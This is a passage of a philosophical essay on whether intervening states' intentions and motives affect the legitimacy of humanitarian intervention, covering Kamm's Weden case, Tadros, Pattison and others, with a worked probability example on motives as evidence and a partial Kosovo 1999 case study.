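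Frowe is answering Alex Bellamy, whose *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention* makes intentions central. She thinks that views based on intentions or motives put the intervener's moral character ahead of the interests of the people it could help. Suppose a government had sent an army to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 purely to impress its neighbours. A Tutsi family in hiding would surely still have wanted the soldiers there, and it is hard to explain to such a family why the government should have kept its army at home.

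This account also avoids giving states credit for luck, which was one of the objections to judging by results. An invader that ends a massacre by accident doesn't satisfy the second criterion if nobody could reasonably have expected it to help. Many of the states that Bellamy would exclude will fail it too, because a state that plans to plunder a province is unlikely to help the people who live there. Frowe and Bellamy disagree most clearly about a state that will probably help people without wanting to.

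Frowe claims that where a state can act to avert significant suffering, *imperfect* intentions or motives do not make it wrong to do so. This is narrower than the claim that intentions never matter to permissibility. A wish for prestige is imperfect, but it is less obvious that the word covers a wish to kill civilians.

### Kamm and the country of Weden

Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher at Rutgers University, does consider intentions as bad as that. According to Blum and Goldberg (2014), in *War for the Wrong Reasons*, Kamm's book *Ethics for Enemies* (2011) implies that a war started for a bad reason is still permissible if it meets three conditions:

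1. Starting the war and fighting it properly will achieve a goal that would be a just cause.
2. The state that starts the war knows this.
3. The state acts on the condition that the goal will be achieved.

Kamm's main example is an imaginary country called Weden. Germany has invaded Norway and is committing genocide there. Weden goes to war with Germany to get cheap oil, and in doing so stops the genocide. The first condition holds because defeating Germany will end the genocide, which is a just cause. The second holds because Weden's leaders know that defeating Germany will end it. The third holds because they would not attack if the genocide were going to continue, since they would then have no excuse to offer other countries. Kamm concludes that Weden acts permissibly, though it deserves no gratitude.

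In another version, Weden's aim is to kill certain civilians. Kamm adds the restriction that Weden may not kill civilians in other ways, or in greater numbers, than a well-meaning and properly conducted intervention would have as a side effect. The civilians who die are therefore no worse off than if a well-meaning country had come to Norway's aid. Without this restriction, the argument would permit Weden to use the genocide as cover for a massacre of its own.

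Weden may, however, have a good intention. A review of Kamm's *Ethics for Enemies* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews examines a version of the case in which Weden attacks Norwegian oil installations that the Germans have seized. The attack causes Germany to give up the invasion and the genocide, and Norway then gives Weden access to its oil. The reviewer points out that the attack gets Weden the oil only by ending the genocide. Weden therefore intends to end the genocide as a means, just as Tesón's thief intends to free the country. Kamm told the reviewer she agrees that a state can have a proper intention when it wants to stop a genocide only as a means. If the reviewer is right, Weden passes Tesón's test as well as Kamm's, and the case doesn't show that intention is irrelevant.

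Kamm would answer by distinguishing acting *because* something will happen from acting *in order to* make it happen. *Intention and Genocide* (Kamm 2025) gives the example of someone who decides to go on living because they will not be in pain. They would not go on if they were in pain, but avoiding pain is not their purpose in living. Similarly, Weden might go to war only on the condition that the war will end the genocide, without aiming to end it.

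She also gives a way to tell the two apart. Suppose bombers destroy a military installation, but would not bother if the local people could quickly rebuild it. They know that the raid will kill civilians and that the survivors will be too grief-stricken to rebuild, so they act because the deaths will occur. The test is what they would do if the raid destroyed the installation but killed nobody. If they would then do something extra to kill the civilians, however easy and safe, they intended the deaths; otherwise, the deaths were only a condition of their acting.

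This check seems to favour the reviewer when applied to Weden. Suppose Weden captured the oil installations and the genocide continued. Weden would lose Norway's favour, or its own excuse, so if an easy further step would end the genocide, Weden would presumably take it. By Kamm's own check, Weden therefore intends to end the genocide.

Kamm's point doesn't depend on Weden. In her 2025 article, a bystander sees an attacker assaulting an innocent stranger. The only way to stop the assault is to injure the attacker, which is risky enough that the bystander has no duty to do it. The bystander decides not to help, but then recognises the attacker as an enemy and intervenes to hurt him. The bystander doesn't intend the stranger to escape, even as a means to something else. Kamm says the bystander still does nothing wrong in injuring the attacker, because all the facts that justify the injury are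 present, whatever the bystander cares about.

Kamm applies the argument to soldiers who can defend their country only by setting off a bomb that will also kill civilians, though not disproportionately many. The soldiers are too lazy to do it until they learn that the dead will make up a large part of an ethnic group they want to destroy. Kamm thinks that setting off the bomb would still be permissible and shouldn't be a crime. Since the Genocide Convention makes such an intention criminal, she proposes revising it to exempt acts that other facts justify.

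Many people will take that conclusion as a refutation, and they must then say what the soldiers should do instead. If the soldiers leave the bomb alone, their country will be conquered. They ought to set it off for a better reason, but people can't usually change their reasons by deciding to. Once the soldiers have only their bad reason, forbidding the act protects the civilians but leaves the country undefended, even though a well-meaning army would have been allowed to kill the same civilians. This shows why a rule against bad intentions is hard to use as advice, though I don't think it proves Kamm right.

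### Must the good reason guide the decision?

Kamm has two more general arguments, and the legal philosopher Victor Tadros answers both in *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For*. The first, which she takes from T. M. Scanlon, is that when we ask whether an act would be wrong, we usually look at whom it would harm and help, not at our own intentions. Tadros replies that people rarely start with an act alone; they start with an aim and ask whether it justifies the harm. A government that wants to stop a massacre asks whether stopping it justifies the deaths that a war will cause. Weden asks whether cheap oil justifies those deaths, and plainly it doesn't. On Tadros's account, the genocide made Weden's war "justifiable", meaning that somebody could have justified it, but the war was not justified, because the genocide played no part in the decision.

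Kamm's other argument is that people have a right that others not harm them, but don't normally have a further right that others act towards them for good reasons. Tadros doesn't dispute this, but he points out that a war kills at least some people who have a right not to be killed, and that whoever infringes such a right needs a justification. In his view, only the considerations that moved the killer can justify the killing.

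This reply works best against a state that gave the genocide no thought. It works less well if Weden would not have intervened had the genocide been going to continue, because the genocide then did affect its decision. Tadros would have to say that it affected the decision in the wrong way. Kamm could also accept that Weden's leaders cannot give a good justification when asked for one, and still hold that they were permitted to intervene.

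The practical difference between them is smaller than it looks, because Tadros doesn't think people should always prevent wrongful acts. He imagines a racist called Derek, who alone can save fifty white people and fifty non-white people. Derek will lose a foot if he saves anyone, so he is permitted to save nobody. But if he saves anyone, he must save all hundred, since saving the second fifty requires no further sacrifice. Derek is willing to save only the white people. This is his only wrongful option, yet others should encourage him to take it if everybody would otherwise die.

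Tadros applies similar reasoning to soldiers. If a government goes to war for oil, and the war is justifiable on humanitarian grounds, a soldier may fight in it on those grounds even though the government has a bad reason. So Tadros condemns the decision to start Weden's war, but he doesn't ask Weden's soldiers to refuse to fight or other countries to obstruct them.

Steinhoff takes a position between these two. He requires the state to know that the other conditions hold and to respect them, meaning that it would not have fought if they had been absent. In his example, Christine shoots Anna dead as Anna is about to kill Bela. In one version, Christine knows that nothing less will save Bela, but she shoots because she has always wanted to shoot somebody in the head. Steinhoff says she is justified, since she would not have shot Anna without knowing that the killing was permitted. In another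 version, Christine is a hired killer who has come to murder Anna, and she realises as she draws her gun that shooting Anna is necessary to save Bela. Steinhoff says she is not justified in this version, because she would have fired anyway.

Steinhoff's requirement of respect is very close to Kamm's third condition. But Tadros reports that Kamm doesn't insist on that condition, and thinks Weden's war may be permissible even if Weden would have fought for the oil without stopping any genocide. Her position seems more consistent than Steinhoff's. If Christine's desire to shoot somebody doesn't count against the shooting, it is odd for her willingness to shoot somebody in other circumstances to count against it. Steinhoff's answer is that the hired killer shows contempt for law and morality, while the other Christine stays within their limits. That is a good reason to lock up the hired killer,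 but a weaker reason to say that she ought to have let Bela die.

### Roger and Rafa

Harvard law professors Blum and Goldberg compare Weden with a case involving two rival tennis players, Roger and Rafa. Roger hates Rafa for always beating him. He sees Rafa assaulting a stranger, with nobody else near enough to help, so he picks up a plank and smashes Rafa's ankle. His only aim is to cripple his rival, but he knows the blow will save the stranger, and he wouldn't have struck without that excuse.

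US criminal and tort law allow a person to use proportionate force if they reasonably believe it is needed to defend someone else. Blum and Goldberg know of no statute or decision that settles whether Roger can rely on this rule, and legal scholars disagree. Paul Robinson argued in 1975 that bad motives don't undermine an otherwise justified act. George Fletcher replied that the person must act for the justifying reason. R. A. Duff has suggested that a badly motivated act should not be a crime if the law required it, but could be one if the law merely permitted it.

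If the courts let Roger go, that would give Kamm's view little support. They might let him go because a jury can't reliably tell whether he would have attacked Rafa anyway, or because they don't want to discourage people from helping strangers. Both are reasons to tolerate some immoral acts. Blum and Goldberg add that a rule that let Roger go would probably also protect a Roger who would have attacked without any excuse, so it doesn't match Kamm's three conditions.

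There are also signs that the courts might not acquit Roger. In many American states, people who provoke an attack on themselves can lose the right to claim self-defence. The Texas courts apply this to someone who provokes an attack as a pretext for killing the attacker. By extension, Roger could lose his defence if he had goaded Rafa into assaulting the stranger. Blum and Goldberg acknowledge that Weden did not provoke Germany's genocide but only took advantage of it. But they see the provocation rule as part of a wider pattern in which the law prohibits an act, grants a privilege to do it in certain circumstances, and withdraws the privilege from those who abuse it.

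Blum and Goldberg's fullest example is a professor who writes a reference for a former student. Defamation law gives referees a privilege that protects them when they make honest mistakes. The professor knows that the student isn't qualified for the job, but instead of saying so, lies out of spite and writes that the student has a drinking problem. The professor would not have lied if the student had been qualified. Blum and Goldberg say that a court should reject the professor's claim to the privilege, even though the student would also have lost the job if the letter had been honest.

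The example is less like Weden than they suggest. An honest referee would not have damaged the student's reputation with a lie, so malice changed what the professor did. Weden, under Kamm's restriction on killing civilians, does what a benevolent state would have done. Their blackmail case has a similar weakness. Everything the blackmailer threatens to reveal may be true, but someone who wanted only to inform the public would publish it without first demanding money.

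Blum and Goldberg have a stronger point when they compare Weden with Sweden. Their Sweden wants to stop the genocide but can bring itself to fight only because cheap Norwegian oil will help pay for the war. Neither country would go to war without the oil. Kamm seems to regard both wars as permissible in the same way, but Blum and Goldberg think that only Weden abuses a privilege, because it is looking for an excuse while Sweden is looking for a way to do the right thing. Most people would feel this difference. Kamm can explain it as a difference in what the two countries deserve from us, and the example gives us no reason to say more, because both countries fight the same war.

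International law doesn't decide the matter either. The United Nations Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council authorisation. It does not require right intention, so a country under attack may fight back for any reason. Blum and Goldberg attribute this mainly to a preference for peace over justice, as the drafters wanted to deter anyone from attacking first. So if Weden's war is illegal, that is because the Council did not authorise it, and the oil makes no difference. But because the rule was written to keep the peace, we can infer little from it about whether Weden acted rightly.

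Kamm replied to Blum and Goldberg in *Response to Six Critics* (2014), and her 2025 article maintains that bad intentions don't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The bystander example in that article also counts against applying Duff's proposal to morality. Duff would excuse bad reasons more readily when the act is a duty. One might similarly argue that a state with a duty to stop a genocide can't do wrong by stopping it, while a state that is merely permitted to stop it must have decent reasons. But Kamm thinks the bystander's intervention is permissible even though the bystander has no duty to intervene.

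### The compatibility test

Wheeler and Jeangène Vilmer also tolerate selfish motives, but they still consider what those motives are. *Saving Strangers* holds that a non-humanitarian motive disqualifies an intervention only if the motive, or the means chosen because of it, undermines a good humanitarian result. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* similarly accepts self-interested motives if and only if they do not contradict the humanitarian goal. They contradict it when the state's interest is opposed to that of the people it is supposed to save.

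As on Grynaviski's account, the strength of a motive doesn't matter. A government that cares almost only about oil can pass if the wells are far from the fighting and the victims lose nothing by the deal. But one moved mainly by pity fails if it also wants to empty the refugee camps on its own territory before winter, and drives people back to villages where militias are still killing.

Jeangène Vilmer sometimes asks for more than the rule requires. He writes that the state's interests should *coincide* with the victims', but many motives, such as a president's hope of re-election, neither coincide nor conflict with anything the victims want. The weaker reading, that the interests must not conflict, is more sensible because the victims have no reason to object to a motive that does them no harm.

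It is also uncertain which interests count. Jeangène Vilmer treats the humanitarian goal and the victims' interests as the same, but in Cambodia they were different. Vietnam wanted to be rid of a dangerous neighbour, which fitted very well with ending the slaughter, but it also wanted an obedient government in Phnom Penh, which conflicted with the Cambodians' interest in governing themselves. Vietnam passes if only stopping mass killing counts. If all the victims' important interests count, it passes for the invasion but probably fails for much of what followed.

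Another problem is that Jeangène Vilmer is willing to call the wars of Vietnam and Tanzania in 1979 humanitarian because of their results, even though neither state aimed to rescue anyone. A motive can't contradict a goal that the state doesn't have, so in these cases the goal must be the result that a rescuer would have aimed at. The two examples are also hard to reconcile with his view that a just cause has to be what made the state intervene. If Vietnam and Tanzania intervened because they had been attacked, they lacked a just cause by that standard. He would do better to give up that account of just cause and keep the two examples.

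The test also has a gap, because it protects only the people the intervention is meant to save. In the nastier version of Kamm's example, Weden wants to kill German civilians, and that wish need not conflict with any interest of the Norwegians. Jeangène Vilmer can exclude such a war only on other grounds, and he does have them, since he requires interveners to obey international humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians.

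### What each author still requires

None of these authors thinks that a good result excuses everything. Even for Tesón, intention matters again when he discusses how a war is fought. He accepts the doctrine of double effect, which allows soldiers to harm bystanders as a side effect but not as an aim or a means, so he could not approve if Weden fought in order to kill civilians. He treats his principles as considerations that "incline our judgment", and a war that breaks one of them may still be justified if the emergency is bad enough.

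| Author | What the intervener must have in mind | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tesón | An intention to free the victims, which may be only a means to something else | The tyranny or anarchy is severe, the victims welcome the intervention, and harm to bystanders is only a side effect; support from democratic states is preferable |
| Frowe | No particular intention or motive, where the state can avert significant suffering | Only force can avert widespread and serious violations of rights, the force is proportionate, and the intervener's actions can reasonably be expected to help |
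| Kamm | No good intention; in the three-condition version, knowledge that the war will achieve a just cause and a refusal to fight otherwise | The war achieves the just cause, and harms civilians no more than a well-meant war would |
| Steinhoff | Knowledge that the other conditions hold, and a refusal to fight if they did not | There is a just cause, which for him includes proportionality, last resort and prospects of success |
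| Tadros | The facts that could justify the war must guide the decision to fight | Those facts are important enough to justify the killing |
| Blum and Goldberg | The good reason must be a real reason for fighting and not an excuse | The circumstances would justify the use of force |
| Wheeler | No particular motive | There is an extreme humanitarian emergency, force is a proportionate last resort, and a good humanitarian result is very likely and not undermined by the motives or means |
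| Jeangène Vilmer | No motive that conflicts with the interests of the victims | There is a just cause such as genocide, mass expulsion or the collapse of the state; force is a proportionate last resort with good prospects; and the intervener obeys humanitarian law and does not abuse the occupation |

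## What do an intervener's motives tell us about what it will do?

When a government starts a war, it has yet to make most of the decisions that will determine whether the war helps anyone, such as which towns to defend, how much danger its soldiers should face, whether to accept a ceasefire and when to withdraw. Anyone judging the war in advance has to predict those decisions, which is easier if they know why the government is fighting. On the evidence view, that is why motives matter. Even Frowe, who requires no particular motive, asks whether observers can reasonably expect the intervener to help, and they could hardly answer without considering what it wants.

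### Pattison on motives and effects

In the 2006 doctoral thesis *Legitimacy and Humanitarian Intervention*, Pattison argues that an intervener's legitimacy depends mainly on how much good it can reasonably expect to do. Pattison holds, as does *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, that a humanitarian intention determines only whether an intervention counts as humanitarian, not whether it is right. Pattison imagines Jason, who intends to rescue Lucy from a prison where she is about to be executed. If Jason is badly equipped and knows that his attempt will only get her tortured before she dies, he should not try, however good his intention.

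Motives matter even less on this account. Suppose there is a humanitarian crisis in Burundi. Zambia wants to intervene out of compassion and can expect to save 10,000 lives. Tanzania wants to intervene to stop raids across its border and can expect to save 10,001. If the two countries are otherwise alike, and their motives make no difference to how they would intervene, Pattison thinks we should clearly prefer Tanzania.

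Most people would probably agree, given those assumptions. But the figure of 10,001 is a forecast, and in a real crisis it would depend partly on what Tanzania wanted. If Tanzania cared only about the raids, it might clear a strip along the border and stop there. So the example shows that motives have little value in themselves, but only if we have already used them to estimate how many people each country would save.

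Pattison also doubts that motives affect results as much as people think. India's probably selfish intervention in 1971 generally succeeded, while the United States' perhaps altruistic intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s largely failed. These cases count against the idea that kinder governments always do better, but they don't show that motives are useless for prediction. India wanted the refugees to go home, and they would not go until the killing stopped. The United States had little at stake in Somalia, and after 18 of its soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced that the troops would leave. Someone who knew both governments' reasons could have predicted that India would be more determined.

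### From motive to result

An intervener's motives can affect the means it chooses. A government that mainly wants to avoid losing soldiers will prefer to bomb from a distance, even if only ground troops could stop militias from going from house to house. A government that wants to overthrow a ruler will arm the ruler's opponents, and may keep arming them when they commit abuses of their own.

In 2011, the UN Security Council authorised states to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Qaddafi's forces, and a NATO-led coalition began bombing. *R2P's "Ulterior Motive Exemption" and the Failure to Protect in Libya* (Bachman, 2015) argues that the coalition's other motives soon turned protection into an attempt to overthrow Qaddafi, and that NATO kept supporting the rebels while they committed war crimes. Bachman thinks this was to be expected, because a state that joins an intervention to gain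 something will try to get it, so the gain becomes part of what the state intends.

That is a reasonable prediction, but it isn't true by definition. In Tesón's slavery example, John can free Trevor and merely hope that Trevor repays the loan. Libya is also hard to interpret, because a coalition that cared only about civilians might have decided that they would never be safe under Qaddafi. Showing that the ulterior motive made the difference would require finding decisions that a purely protective coalition would not have made. Supporting abusive rebels is better evidence of this than removing Qaddafi.

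A selfish motive may also lead a government to believe, before it intervenes, that it has a just cause when it does not. Bachman reports that 949 people were wounded in the first seven weeks of heavy fighting in Misrata, including 22 women and eight children. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that if Qaddafi's forces had been attacking civilian areas indiscriminately, nearly half of the wounded would have been women. Bachman concedes that this sets a high standard, since men may be more exposed in street fighting for other reasons, but thinks the governments that wanted Qaddafi gone had no wish to consider such evidence.

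An intervener's willingness to make sacrifices also matters. In early 1994 Roméo Dallaire commanded about 2,500 United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda. He obtained lists of people the plotters meant to kill and asked permission to seize the plotters' weapons stores. His superiors refused, and after the genocide began the Security Council reduced his force to a token presence. Brown points out that the United States had no substantial material interests in Rwanda, so only altruism could have moved it to act.

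Motives also affect how long an intervener stays. A government may leave before people are safe because it already has what it wanted. Bachman accuses NATO of this in Libya, since it did little for Libyans after Qaddafi's death. A government may also stay long after people are safe because it wants something more, as the United States did when it occupied Cuba.

Seybolt's *Humanitarian Military Intervention* (2007) gives some reason to think that an intervener's strategy matters more than its motives. The book examines 17 military operations of the 1990s, in northern Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia, Rwanda, Kosovo and East Timor, and measures success by the number of lives saved. Most of the operations saved lives. Those that failed did so mainly because the interveners chose an unsuitable strategy, or chose a suitable one without understanding what it would demand of them. A well-meaning government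 with a bad plan can still fail, so it makes sense to examine the plan before the motive.

But a bad plan can itself result from a motive. The United Nations declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area, but its member states would not send enough troops to defend it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town and murdered several thousand Muslims. The member states may have failed to understand what the strategy demanded, or they may have understood it and not cared enough to send the troops.

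### When self-interest helps

Although a lack of concern can lead to half-hearted interventions, self-interest may sometimes lead to better ones. Pattison quotes the 2001 commission's research volume, which concluded from the experience of the 1990s that "humanitarian motives alone rarely suffice to sustain an intervention". A government that acted purely out of compassion will struggle to explain to voters why their soldiers are still dying abroad, while one that also has an interest at stake can justify a large force and a long stay. Richard Falk, who is generally sceptical of humanitarian intervention, says the few successes came when strategic interests coincided with a humanitarian emergency. He says those interests were not strong enough in Syria to justify the likely costs.

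The historical record can't fully establish this, because there are hardly any purely altruistic interventions to compare with the others. Rwanda shows that states may not intervene when they have nothing to gain, but not how well they would have behaved if they had intervened. Still, the argument is plausible, and it means that the evidence view does not favour the least selfish intervener. An observer may prefer a neighbour that is tired of housing refugees to a distant country whose public has just seen upsetting pictures on the news.

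An intervener's motives help predict what it will do if we know whether it needs the rescue to succeed to get what it wants. A government that wants refugees to go home has to make their home safe. A government that wants prestige needs only to look successful for a while, and one that wants an oilfield needs only to protect the oilfield. It also matters when the interest ends. India's interest in East Pakistan ended soon after its victory. If India had wanted a permanent naval base at Chittagong, it might have been as determined to keep its army there as it had been to win the war.

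Interests are also useful evidence because they often outlast the people in charge. A compassionate prime minister may lose an election halfway through an intervention, but the country will still border the place where it intervened. Pattison objects to talk of an intervener's motive partly because an intervener consists of many people who want different things. When we are predicting what an intervener will do, we can often avoid this problem by asking what the people who will make the next few decisions want, and what their likely successors would want.

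### Selectivity

States often intervene in one crisis and ignore a similar one, and critics take this as proof that humanitarian reasons are a pretext. The Carnegie Council's *Inconsistency and the Tragedy of Africa's Neglect* (2001) contrasts Sierra Leone and Kosovo, where its writer served in international missions, and suggests that intervention has less to do with stopping abuses than with the interests of those who intervene.

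Pattison replies that some selectivity is desirable. Suppose that Chad and Algeria both suffer a humanitarian crisis. France might do a great deal of good in Chad, but in Algeria, its former colony, it would face fierce resistance and could destabilise the region. It should therefore intervene only in Chad. Similarly, nobody should send an army to protect Tibetans from China, since that could start a nuclear war. States also have a limited number of troops, so intervening in one country can leave them unable to intervene in another.

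The case is harder when the intervener could succeed in either place. Pattison imagines similar crises in Niger and Mali. The United States could end both, but it intervenes only in Niger, which has oil that the fighting has made hard to reach. Pattison thinks the intervention in Niger is still legitimate, because it will save people there. We should instead criticise the United States for abandoning the Malians.

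This seems right about whether the United States should go to Niger. But Pattison adds that what it does in Mali should not change our assessment unless it affects the intervention in Niger, and on the evidence view that is too restrictive. A customer would want to know that a builder had left someone else's roof unfinished, even though this does nothing to the customer's own roof. The neglect of Mali suggests that the United States went to Niger for the oil. We might then expect it to restore order around the oilfields and make less effort in villages in a distant province. Pattison's own method allows for this, since he uses an intervener's past behaviour to work out its present intention.

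The inference works only if the two crises are alike. According to Sustainable Security's *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?* (2017), how strongly the UN responds depends on a combination of four factors: the amount of suffering, the effects on neighbouring countries, military capabilities and how much the UN has already been involved. In Bosnia, UN members were concerned about the civilians and also wanted to keep refugees from reaching Western Europe. If a state ignores a crisis that differs from the other in several of these ways, we can't tell which difference explains its decision.

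Selectivity can be wrong even if it doesn't help us predict what the intervener will do. In *The Ethics of Humanitarian Intervention in Libya* (2011), Pattison suggests that a state choosing between several permissible interventions should pick the one in which it is likely to do best, chiefly by saving the most lives. If the United States could save five times as many people in Mali as in Niger, but had troops for only one intervention, it would be wrong to choose Niger for its oil.

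### Conduct as evidence

Governments rarely admit to selfish motives, so observers usually have to infer them. Tesón says that "what the intervener does is the best evidence of its intention". He would look at whether the intervener used means consistent with a humanitarian purpose, and whether it helped the country build free institutions afterwards. He dismisses the habit of looking for the real, selfish reason behind every intervention. Every government has some selfish motive, so a cynic can always find one, whatever the government does.

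The second of these indicators comes too late for anyone deciding whether to support the war. It also fits a short operation to stop a massacre less well than it fits Tesón's idea that intervention should end tyranny. Pattison uses a broader range of evidence, including what leaders say and what they have done before. Tesón points out that leaders can lie, but Pattison borrows Wheeler's argument that a government that has publicly justified a war as a rescue must then act in ways it can defend as a rescue. Even an insincere statement may therefore be evidence of how the government will act.

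An intervener will try to win its battles whether it wants to protect people or rob them, so we learn very little about its motives from its efforts to win. A useful test relies on conduct that is likely from a government with a protective aim but unlikely from one using a pretext, or the reverse. The table gives six such tests for armed interventions, some of which could be adapted to restrictions on chips.

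| Question | More likely with a protective aim | More likely with a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war, has the government prepared for what comes after victory? | It has police, food and shelter ready | Its plans end when it has taken what it wants |
| How does it respond to an offer that would end the abuses but give it nothing else? | It checks whether the offer is credible and accepts if it is | It makes new demands |
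| Will it accept extra costs to spare the people it is rescuing? | It uses slower or riskier tactics near civilians | It uses the cheapest tactics that will win |
| What does it guard when it is short of troops? | Camps and towns | Oil wells and bases |
| What does it do once people are safe? | It gives up territory and control | It finds reasons to keep them |
| What has it done in similar crises where it had nothing to gain? | It gave some help | It did nothing |

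None of these tests is conclusive. A government may reject an offer because it has good reason to distrust the dictator who made it. It may guard an oil well because the rebels would otherwise use the revenue to buy weapons. The results still change how likely it is that the government has a protective aim, and we can work out by how much if we can estimate how often governments with and without that aim would do the same thing.

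### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that in 50 of 100 interventions the government has a protective aim, perhaps alongside selfish ones, and in the other 50 protection is only a pretext. We don't know which kind we are looking at, so the probability of a protective aim is 0.5. We then learn that the army has sent its last spare battalion to an oilfield and left a refugee camp unguarded. Suppose 80% of governments using a pretext would do this, and 20% of those with a protective aim.

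That makes 40 governments of the first kind and 10 of the second. Of the 50 governments that would leave the camp unguarded, only 10 have a protective aim, so the probability falls to 0.2. The same calculation can be written using Bayes' rule, which is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(protective aim | act) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If the army had guarded the camp instead, the probability would have risen to 0.8.

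Suppose we learn only that the government has signed a profitable trade agreement with the country's new leaders. This is self-serving, but governments that really want to protect people also like profitable agreements. If 60% of each kind would sign one, that makes 30 of each, and the probability stays at 0.5. Critics who collect examples of an intervener's gains often mistakenly count such acts as evidence of a pretext.

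The result also depends on how confident we were of a protective aim to begin with. If we were 90% confident, the unguarded camp would reduce our confidence only to about 69%. If we were 10% confident, it would reduce it to below 3%. Two people can therefore agree about what the act shows and still disagree about the government's aim. If Tesón's cynic thinks a pretext would explain guarding the camp just as well as abandoning it, and that a protective aim would too, then neither act should change the cynic's opinion, which rests entirely on what he or she believed at the start.

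The probability of a protective aim matters because it affects what we should expect next. Suppose a government with a protective aim has a 90% chance of keeping the refugees safe through the winter, and one using protection as a pretext has a 30% chance. The refugees' overall chance was 60% before we heard about the oilfield and is 42% now. If someone else had a 50% chance of protecting them, the news would give us a reason to prefer that intervener.

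Nobody has reliable figures like these for real wars, and it is easy to count the same evidence twice. If the army also sends its engineers to the oilfield, that may be part of the same order, so it shouldn't reduce the probability by as much again.

### Does motive still count once we know the conduct?

If we learn about motives mainly from conduct, it may seem pointless to use them to predict conduct. We could just say that an army which guarded the camp last month will probably guard it next month.

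This works as long as circumstances stay the same. Suppose two armies have each guarded a refugee camp for six months, and their conduct has been identical. One army's government wants the refugees to be able to go home, and the other's wants to use the airfield beside the camp. If the fighting moves north and the airfield loses its value, the second army will probably leave, and we couldn't have predicted that from its record at the camp. If we know an intervener's motive, we can tell which changes in circumstances are likely to change its conduct. So evidence of motive that doesn't come from conduct, such as Haksar's confidential memo of 1971, can still be useful even when we already know a lot about what the intervener has done.

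Motives also help us guess at conduct we can't see. Outsiders may not know what orders the soldiers have received, how they treat prisoners or which peace offers the government has turned down in private. If we have good reason to think a government wants to prolong a war, we should be more worried about those things than if we think it wants to withdraw.

Once a war is over and historians know everything the intervener did, its motives add no further evidence about what it did. Someone who holds only the evidence view would then ignore them in judging that war. Tadros would disagree, because he thinks a killing is justified only if the killer acted for the right reasons. The disagreement is clearest in Kamm's case of the bystander who injures an attacker out of hatred and thereby saves a stranger. We know what the bystander did and what came of it, so we don't need the motive to predict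 anything about the rescue. If the bystander still acted wrongly, motives must matter in some way that the evidence view leaves out. Otherwise, the hatred is relevant only to what we think of the bystander and to what the bystander might do on meeting the attacker again.

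## How do these positions judge Kosovo and Iraq?

NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 over its treatment of the Albanians of Kosovo, and in 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq. Both wars ended a brutal government's control over a population, and in both the attacking states had interests of their own. But NATO's leaders said from the first night that they were protecting civilians, while the leaders who invaded Iraq went to war mainly over weapons and increasingly emphasised the suffering of Iraqis over time. If right intention matters, that difference might help explain why many people accepted the first war and condemned the second.

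### Kosovo in 1999

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia. Slobodan Milošević had taken away its autonomy in 1989. In 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces fought an Albanian guerrilla movement there and drove several hundred thousand civilians from their homes. Talks in France broke down early in 1999, when Milošević refused to let a NATO-led force into the province, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. The Security Council had already called the situation a threat to peace. But as Pattison notes, none of its resolutions expressly authorised force, and Russia and China made clear that they would veto any that did.

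Milošević gave in after 78 days. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of experts that the Swedish government appointed, later estimated that about 863,000 civilians had fled the province or been driven out during the bombing. Another 590,000 were displaced inside it, and about 10,000 people, most of them Albanians, were killed. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO's bombs. Most of the refugees returned within weeks of the Serbian withdrawal, and a large part of the Serb and Roma minorities then fled reprisals.

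These figures make it hard to judge the war by its results, because most of the expulsions took place while NATO was bombing. The war reversed them, but nobody can say how many people Milošević would have driven out if NATO had done nothing.

### What Clinton and Blair said

In his televised address on 24 March, President Clinton said NATO was acting mainly to protect the people of Kosovo from a military offensive, to prevent a wider war in a region where earlier conflicts had spread, and to stand united with its allies. He added that looking away would discredit NATO. In a speech in Chicago on 22 April, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called it a just war, fought for values and not for territory. But he also proposed five questions for deciding when to intervene, and the last was whether national interests were involved. He thought it mattered that the expulsions were happening in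 such an unstable part of Europe.

Neither leader hid these interests. NATO had threatened Milošević for months and would have looked weak if it had not carried out the threat, especially with its fiftieth anniversary due in April. Refugees were also straining Albania and Macedonia, and a collapse in Macedonia might have drawn in other states.

The British government also gave Parliament a humanitarian legal justification. According to *Iraq and the Use of Force* (Cryer and Simester, 2006), it argued that states may use force without the Security Council's express authorisation in exceptional circumstances, when nothing else can avert an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe.

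Whether NATO passes the main-purpose test in Kosovo depends on what "primary" means. If it refers to what NATO was mainly trying to do, NATO fairly clearly passes, because it demanded that Serbian forces leave and that the refugees be allowed to return. If it means that NATO would have fought for the Albanians' sake alone, NATO may well fail. The same governments had done very little in Rwanda five years earlier, when they had no alliance to hold together and no refugees heading for their borders.

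The compatibility test is easier to apply. Governments that wanted the refugees to leave Macedonia had to make Kosovo safe. The wish to keep NATO credible was less closely tied to the Albanians' safety, since NATO needed only to be seen to win. But NATO had publicly defined winning as a Serbian withdrawal and the refugees' return, so by then it could not easily keep its credibility without achieving both.

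Pattison judges that NATO's intention in Kosovo was humanitarian. Its leaders repeatedly said they wanted to end the crisis, their actions showed a strong desire to end it, and they had intervened in Bosnia for similar reasons. Pattison leaves motives out of this judgment. He thinks it is extremely difficult to know whether Clinton cared about the Albanians or wanted to distract voters from the Monica Lewinsky affair.

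### Bombing from 15,000 feet

NATO's conduct is the most disputed part of Pattison's evidence. Clinton said in the same address that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight a war, which signalled to Milošević that he need not prepare for an invasion. NATO's aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many Serbian air defences. No NATO soldier died in combat, but aircraft at that height could do little to stop paramilitaries from emptying a village.

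Flying high also made some mistakes more likely. Altitude matters less when a crew aims a guided bomb at a building chosen in advance than when a pilot must decide whether the vehicles below belong to an army. On 14 April NATO pilots attacked what they took for a military convoy near Đakovica and killed about 70 refugees.

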